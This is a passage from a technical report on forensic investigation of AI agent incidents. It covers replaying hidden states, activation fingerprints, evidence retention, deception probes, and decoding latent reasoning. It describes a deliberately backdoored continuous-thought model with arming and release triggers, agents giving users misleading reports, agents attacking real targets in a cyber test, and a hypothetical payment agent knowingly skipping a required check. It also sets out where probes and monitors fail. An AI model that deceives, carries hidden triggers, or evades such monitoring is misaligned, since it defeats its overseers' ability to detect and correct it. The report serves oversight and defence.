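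These differences stay tiny until they change a word. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the two answers diverged from that word on. The team ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 settings, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both figures fell to zero with 32-bit numbers. But recomputing in 32-bit after an incident would not recover the original states, because the original run used 16-bit rounding.

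An investigator who wants the original hidden states should therefore feed the recorded tokens back into the model instead of having it generate the text again, so that a rounding difference cannot change the words. Ong and colleagues compared the original hidden states with states recomputed this way. At the 2,048th generated token, 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers in the final state had the same exponent, the part of a number that sets its rough size. The share was about 91% across all 4,096 numbers in the state, because small numbers are more vulnerable to rounding. The errors grew only moderately with the length of the text.

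A recomputed state is therefore a close copy of the original, which is probably good enough for a clear-cut reading. If a conclusion depends on a borderline value, the investigator can replay the episode under several hardware and batch settings to check whether it holds.

### How errors travel through continuous thoughts

Writing out a token discards small errors, because if a rounding difference doesn't change which token the model picks, the next step receives exactly the same token as before. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) calls this a "discretization-reset". The reset is incomplete because attention still reads slightly altered hidden states from earlier positions. But those errors can pass through only a fixed number of layers, whereas an error in a continuous thought is fed back into the first layer and passes through the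 whole stack again.

Zou and colleagues derive how the error grows if each step adds independent noise:

average ‖E_M‖² ≤ dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

E_M is the difference between the two runs after M steps, d is the width of the hidden state, σ² is the variance of the noise in each number, and L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a difference. The paper writes the formula as an equality, but it gives only an upper limit because L is a maximum. With L = 1.05, the limit on the squared error is 7.8 times that of a single step after six thoughts and about 170,000 times after 100. With L = 0.9, it never exceeds 5.3 times, even for a very long chain. Replaying without stored vectors may therefore work well for a short chain of thoughts but not for a long one.

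Experiments support the idea that putting some of the reasoning into words limits the damage from noise. *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) injected noise into the hidden states of a 1-billion-parameter model solving school arithmetic problems. A version that wrote occasional tokens among its latent steps was clearly more robust than Coconut, which wrote none. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) found that turning each step into language and back also made a model more robust, but required more computing. Both experiments used artificial noise, so they don't show how far a continuous-thought model would drift between two real GPUs. An operator can avoid the problem by storing the vectors, which takes 16 KB per step.

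### Making inference repeatable

An operator can also run its models so that the same request always produces the same bits. The usual method, which researchers at Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, uses batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that keep the order of additions fixed however requests are batched. vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models, both offer such modes.

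In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether those modes work. They call a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token. One of their tests compares generating a text token by token with processing the finished text in one go. An investigator makes the same switch when replaying recorded text, because processing it in one go is faster.

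| Software and mode | Llama 3.1 8B: exact matches out of 384 | Gemma 3 4B: exact matches out of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative ways of computing attention. The results vary so much between models that a record showing the operator turned on a deterministic mode is weak evidence that a replay will be exact. Vosti, which Qin and colleagues designed to meet their definition, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

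Exact repeatability slows a server down. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server can produce per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch in which one request that needed determinism forced all the others onto the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%. If an operator's payment agents share a server with other work, making only the agents' outputs repeatable can therefore slow the other work too.

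CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' own system, slows inference less than batch-invariant kernels do. It keeps most of the fast kernels, processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to the same size. In their example with 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary system, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels.

CoRun's guarantee does not cover a change of GPU architecture, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs sharing the model. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) similarly argues that two implementations can each be perfectly repeatable and still produce different outputs. For an exact replay years later, an operator may have to keep its old GPUs and software as well as the weights.

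### Checking that the states belong to the incident

An outside investigator who receives hidden states from an operator needs to know that they came from the right model and inputs. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show that nobody has changed the file. It doesn't work for recomputed states, because an honest replay that differs by a single bit would produce a completely different hash and fail the test.

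Activation fingerprints allow for small differences when hidden states are recomputed. TOPLOC, a method from Ong and colleagues, takes the 128 largest values in the final hidden state once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes, or about 8 MB per million tokens. In their tests, it detected every change of model, prompt and number format with no false alarms.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses smaller changes such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Its alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a few, then measures the distance between the stored result and the recomputed one. With only two tokens, this method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1. An 8-bit attention cache,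 a subtler change, was harder to detect when the original run and the check used different types of GPU. In that case, near-perfect detection required 7.25 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 32 with TOPLOC.

Token-DiFR, a method from the same paper, needs no stored activations. The investigator runs the model over the recorded text with the original random seed and checks whether it would have produced the same tokens. More than 98% match when the operator has used the model it claims, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. The invoice agent wrote only five words about the payment, so an investigator would have to pool them with its other output. A model that reasons in vectors writes less, which leaves fewer tokens to check.

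Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it and store activation fingerprints that match perfectly. The fingerprints show that the states fit the text, but not that the model wrote it. An operator could use the same trick to support a doctored transcript after an incident. To prevent this, the operator should send the fingerprints to an outside party as the agent works. Investigators also cannot recover the full hidden state from a fingerprint, so they still need a replay.

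Cryptographic proofs can give stronger guarantees, but early versions were far too slow. Ong and colleagues cite a system that took 986 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a newer design for commercial services. The design stores about 32 bytes per parameter, or 2.2 TB for a 70-billion-parameter model. It can reuse its cryptographic commitment to the weights when the operator changes a hidden prompt.

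### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's working memory. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order of volatility for AI systems. The right-hand column applies that order to the invoice case.

| Order | Evidence | In the invoice case |
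|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPU memory | Hidden states from the moments before the payment |
| 2 | Full context given to the model | The email, forged note, rules and instructions as the model received them |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | The payment request on its way out |
| 4 | Server memory and the agent software's running state | The queue of unpaid invoices |
| 5 | Serving logs | Which model version handled the request |
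| 6 | Searchable document store | The payment rules, which the company may since have edited |
| 7 | Stored agent traces and memory | The action log |
| 8 | Model checkpoints and weights | The model that made the payment |
| 9 | Training data and history | How the model learned to treat rules and deadlines |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovery from GPU memory "largely aspirational" with current tools, because it usually requires equipment or software that was in place before the incident. This limitation makes the loss of written reasoning especially serious. Readable reasoning would be in the logs or stored traces (levels 5 and 7), but unrecorded continuous thoughts exist only in GPU memory (level 1). Replay can recover them from the context and the weights (levels 2 and 8) if both survive.

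Different organisations usually hold the transcripts and the model weights needed to recompute hidden states. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files left by OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The session transcripts were the most informative, recording conversations, reasoning and tool calls. Their inventory also includes settings, credentials and the agent's memory files, but no hidden states or model weights. A company like the invoice agent's owner would have much the same material and would need the model's provider to run the replay.

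A replay needs the exact tokens that reached the model, and even a good transcript may not record them exactly. Agent software may shorten old messages or add instructions that the user never sees.

### Keeping a retired model

Weights are among the more stable items on the list, but only for whoever holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may silently update or retire a model between an incident and the investigation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so the version can change even during a short delay.

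They recommend that whoever holds the weights hash and sign them, save checkpoints and record everyone who handles the evidence. But a hash made after the incident shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was hashed. Proving that this file was running when the agent paid the invoice requires a serving log that recorded the same hash at the time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the missing safeguard model version attestation: a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings and retrieved documents that produced it.

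Storage space is a weak reason to delete a retired model. At 2 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB, about as much as the full hidden states of 107,000 positions in the 80-layer example. It is harder to keep compatible hardware and software working and to protect the weights from theft.

### Hidden states contain private text

Anyone with the model's weights can often turn stored hidden states back into the original text, so the states are not reliably anonymous. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a standard transformer almost never produces the same final hidden state for two different texts. Their algorithm works through the stored states one position at a time, trying tokens until one reproduces the state. It recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 small's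 hidden states, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

Attacks also work on longer texts. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens, including in tests on medical conversations. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 and concluded that its final hidden states are "as sensitive as the original text". Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states should have the same legal protection as the prompts they encode. The invoice agent's states would contain bank details and supplier correspondence, so deleting the emails would not remove that information if the states were kept.

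If someone had edited the forged note in the log after the payment, investigators could recover its original wording from hidden states stored during the run. Słowikowski and Majewski's method also shows where a reconstruction has failed, because the mismatch with the stored state jumps sharply at the first wrong token. These methods recover what the model read but do not explain why it acted. They also depend on a fixed list of possible tokens, so they cannot decode a continuous thought in the same way.

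### A minimal evidence package

For replay, an operator needs to keep the following, with sizes based on the examples above:

| Item | Which models | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens that the model received and wrote | All | 4 bytes per token |
| Weights and tokenizer, with a hash recorded when the agent ran | All | 140 GB per version for 70 billion parameters |
| Sampling settings and seed, number format, software versions, GPU type and count | All | A few KB |
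| Every vector fed back into the model, without further rounding | Continuous-thought | 16 KB per step |
| Starting state or seed, repetitions per token and loop settings | Recurrent-depth | A few bytes per token if a seed is enough |
| Activation fingerprints, lodged with an outside party at the time | All | 8 bytes per token |
| Record of who has held or copied the evidence | All | A few KB |

Suppose the invoice episode was 20,000 tokens long and included 50 continuous thoughts. Apart from the weights, the package would take up about 1 MB, while all the hidden states together would take up 26 GB. If the operator does not control the weights, or expects to replace its hardware soon, it should also save the full hidden states around each payment while the agent is running.

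## Searching hidden states for a known kind of behaviour

An 80-layer model processing a 20,000-token invoice episode produces 1.6 million hidden states. An investigator who knows what to look for can search them with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one chosen property. The two properties that matter in the invoice case are whether the model represented a phone call as required and whether it represented the call as already made.

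### Building a probe

The investigator first collects episodes with known answers. To find out whether the agent represented the call as already made, they could stage several hundred invoices, include a colleague's confirmation of the call in half of them, and label each episode by whether it contains the confirmation. They then run the agent's model on every episode and save its hidden states.

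Episodes differ in length, so the investigator has to pool each one's hidden states into a single vector or score. The simplest way is to average them over all positions at one layer, usually near the middle of the network, but this can fail badly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they surrounded a harmful request with very large amounts of code, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks, while a probe that scored every window of ten tokens and kept the highest score missed 3%. Averaging could also miss the telephone call, which might occupy only a few of the invoice agent's 20,000 positions.

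The usual way to fit the classifier is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b),  σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here h is the pooled hidden state, w is a list with one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for episodes labelled "call made" and close to 0 for the others. To use several layers, the investigator can fit a separate score for each layer and learn how much weight to give each score.

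The investigator then chooses a threshold using episodes kept out of training. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. An investigator deciding which episodes to examine can use a lower threshold than one deciding what to tell a court.

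The last step is to run the probe on each token of the stored incident. This produces a timeline of scores, which *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) calls a probe trajectory. In the invoice case, the timeline could show whether the "call made" score rose when the agent read the forged note or only just before the payment.

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the definition:

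AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen true case and S⁻ the score of a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means every true case scores higher than every false one. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an investigator can't tell from it how many true cases the probe will catch at a particular threshold.

### Asking new questions about old episodes

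Investigators often think of the right question only after an incident. If the hidden states still exist, they can train a probe for that question and run it on episodes from months earlier. Organisations already search old transcripts in a similar way, which can reveal an attack but not a motive that the agent never wrote down. After agents attacked real people and organisations in one of its tests, the UK's AI Security Institute searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

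Storing hidden states for a search on this scale takes a lot of space. For the 80-layer model, one layer's states take up 328 MB per 20,000-token episode, or 328 TB for a million episodes. Averaging each layer's states over the episode before saving them would reduce the total for all 80 layers to 1.3 TB, but would lose brief signals like those that Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe missed. The operator could also keep only the tokens and recompute the states when needed, but would then have to run the model over 20 billion tokens. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a probe at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's, but that figure applies only if the hidden states are already available.

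The investigator also needs the model version that made the payment, in addition to the saved states. The weights in w apply to the hidden states of one version, so the investigator has to run the staged episodes through that same version. An operator that saved every hidden state but deleted the model could no longer train a probe for a new question.

An investigator without the weights could run the recorded text through a different, openly available model and probe that instead. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentDecept* with agents that carried out everyday tasks and sometimes gave users misleading reports. They passed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on its hidden states. This can help find misleading reports, but the hidden states come from a model that read the transcript afterwards, so they are not evidence of what the agent computed when it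 acted.

### Comparing written and latent reasoning

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested how much an observer loses when a model reasons in vectors, called continuous thoughts. They compared four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used continuous thoughts. SIM-CoT adds to CODI a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the matching continuous thought.

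The models answered school arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with and without a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". A model counted as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the suggested one. The hint always gave the correct answer, so a monitor had to distinguish models that followed the hint from models that would have got the answer right anyway. If the hints had been wrong, a monitor could have spotted reliance by checking whether the model's answer matched the hint.

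At first the latent models made poor use of the hints in arithmetic. CODI's accuracy even fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four versions to use hints and saved copies that relied on them to different degrees. By the end of fine-tuning, accuracy with a hint was above 93% on both tasks, and accuracy without one had barely changed.

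The monitors received only the run with the hint. Some were fine-tuned language models whose input was the answer alone, the answer with its written reasoning, or the answer with words decoded from the continuous thoughts. The probes took hidden states from six layers at the answer tokens, with learned weights for each position and layer. The table shows average AUROC on the original datasets and on new datasets of the same general kind. The scores on the original datasets are calculated from the new scores and the average changes that Ferreira and colleagues report, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

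| Model and monitor | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: new | Questions: original | Questions: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI, answer text only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI, text decoded with the logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI, probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
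| SIM-CoT, probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning, probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

In arithmetic, probing CODI's hidden states detected reliance on a hint almost as well as reading written reasoning did. The written reasoning was useful because it often contradicted the answer when a model had relied on the hint. The last written calculation disagreed with the answer in 79% of those cases, compared with 4% of the others. On everyday questions, where more than one plausible argument can support an answer, the rates were only 26% and 7%. To test whether mismatches helped the text monitor, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from random other questions, and the monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

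Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in words. Their results support this for hints, but following a hint takes very little reasoning. The best probes read the answer tokens, and they worked just as well on the model that did no intermediate reasoning. Probes restricted to the continuous thoughts recovered some of the signal, and did better on arithmetic than on the everyday questions. The study therefore shows that probes can detect a hint's effect at the point where the model gives its answer, but it is much weaker evidence that they could recover a long plan.

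The drop on new everyday questions is a serious problem for investigators, because a probe nearly always has to be applied to an incident that differs from the examples it was trained on. The SIM-CoT probe fell to 0.53, which is close to guessing, and the CODI probe fell by 0.17, while the probes on the other two models fell by only 0.05 or 0.06.

The study covers one small base model and one behaviour, which the researchers had to induce by fine-tuning. The invoice payment still resembles their test more closely than most agent work does, because it was an easy decision that one misleading message may have changed.

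### Planted misaligned reasoning

A model might also reason about doing harm and then give a harmless answer. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, deliberately trained a small continuous-thought model to do this, using Coconut's training method on GPT-2 (124 million parameters). The training data, MoralChain, contains 12,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning in five steps.

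Two trigger words in the prompt controlled the behaviour. The arming trigger accompanied immoral reasoning, and the release trigger allowed that reasoning to affect the answer. Ramjee used GPT-4o to judge the answers to 1,000 test situations.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning used in training | Answers judged moral |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release | Moral | 93.8% |
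| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

An investigator who saw only the answers could hardly tell an armed model from an ordinary one. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. These two kinds of prompt lead to different answers. Ramjee then tested the probes on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with neither, whose answers look alike. A probe on the first continuous thought was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3% at the sixth.

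Ramjee interprets this as planning followed by suppression, in which the model starts with misaligned reasoning and then corrects it. If so, an operator that saved only the last thought before an answer would lose most of the evidence.

The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. The arming trigger was present in one half of the training comparison and one half of the test comparison, so the probe may have detected a trace of that word in the hidden states, and the trace may have faded over six steps. A model could also produce the answers in the table by checking whether both triggers are present, without any immoral reasoning. A second meaningless word that armed nothing would have been a useful control. The results show that continuous thoughts can carry a detectable difference that the answers do not reveal, but it is less clear that the difference is misaligned reasoning.

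### Choosing the training examples

The staged invoices have the same flaw. A probe trained on episodes with and without a confirmation may learn to detect the words of the confirmation. The forged note was in the real agent's input, so this probe could give a high score whether or not the model accepted what the note said.

Ferreira and colleagues' design suggests a better way to label the episodes. The investigator could put a note in every staged episode, run each one again without it, and label the episode "deceived" only if removing the note made the agent ask for a call. The investigator would give the probe only the runs with a note, so it could not predict the label from the note's presence alone.

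Training a second classifier on the text of the log also helps. Gao points out that a model calculates its hidden states from its input, so in principle they contain no information about its behaviour that the full input lacks. In practice, a probe can benefit from calculations the model has already done. At thresholds set for 5% false alarms, adding hidden states to a text classifier raised detection of high-stakes requests from 38% to 64% and prediction of refusals from 61% to 72%. Gao found no improvement when predicting whether an agent would obey instructions planted in a tool result, which is the test most like the forged note.

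A badly chosen training set can reverse a probe's results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares probes trained to read the truth from models that sometimes answered falsely. Those trained on both compliant and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.000, while those trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero, meaning they ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. More varied training examples can help. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes scoring above 0.96 on clean tests were fragile when conditions changed. After training on a wider range of writing styles, they averaged about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles.

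Even a good deception probe may detect only some of the explanations that matter. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) links the success of such probes to internal conflict, where a model represents one thing and presents another. The invoice agent might show this conflict if it knowingly skipped the call. It would have no reason to if it misread the rule or believed the note, so the investigator could not tell from a low score which of these happened.

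These difficulties are worst for a new kind of incident. The investigator may have only one real example, which is not enough to train a classifier, and must guess which staged episodes resemble it. Investigators also can't train a probe for an explanation they haven't thought of. Open-ended decoding, which turns hidden states into words without a fixed question, is meant to address this problem.

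### Rare cases among a million episodes

Suppose the operator has a million stored payment episodes, and in 10 of them the agent knowingly skipped a required check. A probe that catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9 of those 10 episodes and about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. UK AISI ran the challenge behind its incident 122 times and found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 runs. The table shows the results of applying the same hypothetical probe to those runs, and of adding a second check with the same error rates for the million episodes.

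| Search | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million episodes, 10 true cases | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |
| The same, after a second independent check | About 8 | About 100 | 7.5% |
| 122 runs, 10 true cases | 9 | About 1 | 89% |

It is common to run a filter that uses little compute, followed by a more careful check. Anthropic searched its transcripts this way, and Kramár and colleagues got fewer errors when they sent a language model the 8% of prompts about which their probe was least certain. The second row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if the same suspicious text triggers both. If the model being investigated reasons in vectors, there is also no chain of thought for the second check to use, so it may not be able to identify which of the 10,000 flags are correct.

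Real probes may not match the hypothetical one. Zhang and colleagues' best probe, which detects false claims, had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 honest episodes. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it caught 7 of the 37. At 5%, it caught all 37. However, these false-alarm rates are per turn, and an average episode had 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, more than half of honest episodes would have at least one at the 5% setting.

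Gao's test with planted instructions produced an even larger gap. A probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 true cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. For two of the other monitors, one of which also used text, thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 19 to 20% on new cases.

It also takes many innocent cases to establish that false alarms are rare. Gao gives the minimum number m needed to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α, with a chance δ of being wrong:

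m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, m is 59, and for a 1% rate it is 299. For half of the flags in the million-episode search to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about 9 in a million. Guaranteeing that rate would take roughly 330,000 independent innocent cases.

Probes are more useful when investigators already know which episode to examine. If they think there is a one-in-three chance that the invoice agent knowingly skipped the call, a positive result from the probe with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises that to about 98%, provided those rates hold for this incident. But stored states make it easy to test many questions. With 20 independent probes, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will flag an innocent episode. Investigators should therefore record their questions and thresholds before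 scoring the incident, and report every probe they ran.

### Information the model may not have used

An accurate probe shows that hidden states contain information about a property, but the model may not have used that information to choose its action. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. But in all seven models tested, changing the hidden states in line with what the probes had learned failed to correct the answers. The change may have been too crude, or the probes may have read a signal that had little influence on the answer.

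Suppose two probes show that the invoice agent represented the phone call as required but did not represent it as made. This pattern fits an agent that knowingly skipped the call. But the agent had just read the rule, so its hidden states might contain the requirement even if it paid because of the exemption for long-standing suppliers. To tell which explanation is right, the investigator has to change what the agent represents about the call and see whether it still pays.

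## Translating hidden states into words

If nobody has guessed why the invoice agent paid, a probe will not find the reason, and the investigator needs a method that turns a hidden state into words without a fixed question. These methods range from a single matrix multiplication to a pair of language models trained for days, and the ones that produce the most readable text are the hardest to check.

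### The logit lens

The logit lens uses the model's own output layer as the translator. The investigator applies that layer to a state that the model never turned into a word:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, norm rescales it as the model would, W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. The method suits continuous thoughts, which are final-layer states that the model would have turned into tokens if it had been reasoning in words.

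*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) shows how well this can work. A small Coconut model had to calculate how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. A person would write 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The top entries in the lists for the model's vectors included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. The numbers 3, 10, 5 and 8 ranked a little lower in the lists and appeared just before the results they produce.

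Each entry in a list is a single token, so the lens cannot show "finance has already rung them" as one idea. It also misses anything the model stores in a form that doesn't resemble a word. Some errors are easy to notice, such as when one CODI vector's list for a question about yogurt contained "video" alongside "60", a correct intermediate result. A sensible but misleading word is harder to catch. If "confirmed" came first in a list for the invoice agent, the model might have treated the call as made, or only carried the word over from the forged note.

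The method may also work less well on recurrent-depth models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues in which the word lists became less meaningful as depth increased.

### Checking a decoded trace without knowing the answer

A vector is worth translating only if the outcome depended on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used the Coconut and CODI methods to train GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in six vectors, called continuous thoughts, on arithmetic problems and two kinds of logic puzzle. They then cut the reasoning short and recorded how many vectors each model needed before its answer stopped changing. On the logic puzzles, these latent models needed on average 0 to 4% of their vectors, while models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98% of their written steps. On arithmetic, the latent models needed 23 to 69% of their vectors.

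Aswal and colleagues had found the same thing on a puzzle about following links through a graph. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also explain why latent models had seemed to reason through such puzzles. They trained models to answer directly, after reasoning in words, or after continuous thoughts, all on the same data. On the logic puzzles, answering directly worked about as well as using continuous thoughts, so the latent models' earlier advantage probably came from their training. An investigator could decode a sensible sentence from one of these continuous thoughts and learn nothing about why the model answered as it did.

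Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore tried to decode only the arithmetic. They first searched the top ten tokens for a known correct solution, allowing numbers from the question to fill gaps. They found one for 93% of the right answers from Coconut on GPT-2 and for 65 to 71% of those from the other three models. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up only 2 to 8% of the time, so chance explains few of the matches. Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones.

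The correct solution also appeared in 24 to 36% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly. In one problem, the right answer was 60 and the model answered 140. Both numbers were in the list, with 140 at the top. An investigator who finds the correct reasoning has therefore not shown that the model followed it.

A second method, forward chaining, does not need a known solution. It takes the highest-ranked whole number at each vector as the result of a step, lists the calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by changing a number in the prompt. In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and the total number given out is 10 times what they have together. One vector decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, 5 + 22 − 10. When the researchers changed the 5 to a 6, the vector decoded to 16, which matches the first calculation; the second would have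 given 18.

Each step faces three such tests. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found and verified a complete trace for 93% of right answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. Across the study, the method verified a trace for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Coconut was harder to read on the larger Llama model, where the share of verified traces was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

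Incidents are usually failures, and forward chaining does worst on failures. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the models skip steps when they go wrong, which would leave nothing to decode at those points. How far this applies to an agent depends on how it failed. If the invoice agent misread the rule, its reasoning failed much as a model's does when it gets a sum wrong. If it knowingly skipped the call, every step of its reasoning may have worked as usual, even though its employer didn't want the result, and those steps might decode as well as the steps behind a right answer. In that case, investigators would manage to explain deliberate-looking incidents more often than blunders, and could overestimate how common deliberate ones are.

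### SIM-CoT's decoder

The logit lens works on Coconut and CODI partly by luck, since nothing in their training requires a continuous thought to resemble a word. SIM-CoT, one of the models that Ferreira and colleagues probed, is trained with a decoder that learns to write out the reasoning step each continuous thought replaces. Training also adjusts the reasoning model to reduce the decoder's errors, which pushes the continuous thoughts towards a form that the decoder can translate. The model doesn't need the decoder to answer questions, but an investigator who has kept it can feed in a stored continuous thought and get back a whole written step.

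The decoder's output looks much more like a lost trace than a list of tokens does, and its errors are harder to see. A decoder trained only to write reasoning steps will write one for any vector, including one that had no effect on the answer. Investigators can test the decoder by giving it vectors from unrelated problems. If the steps it writes still fit the original problem, they don't come from the vector. Developers also need written solutions to train the decoder, and these are plentiful for school arithmetic but not for deciding whether to trust an email about a bank account.

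### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe hidden states without anyone supplying the right descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in the place where a word would normally go and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only those passages and tries to rebuild the original vector. Training reduces the average error:

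L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,  z ~ V(h)

V is the verbalizer, z is the description it writes, and R is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average hidden state. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA's error is 0.3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. Anthropic's NLAs for three Claude models explained 60 to 80%, so their reconstructions missed 20 to 40%.

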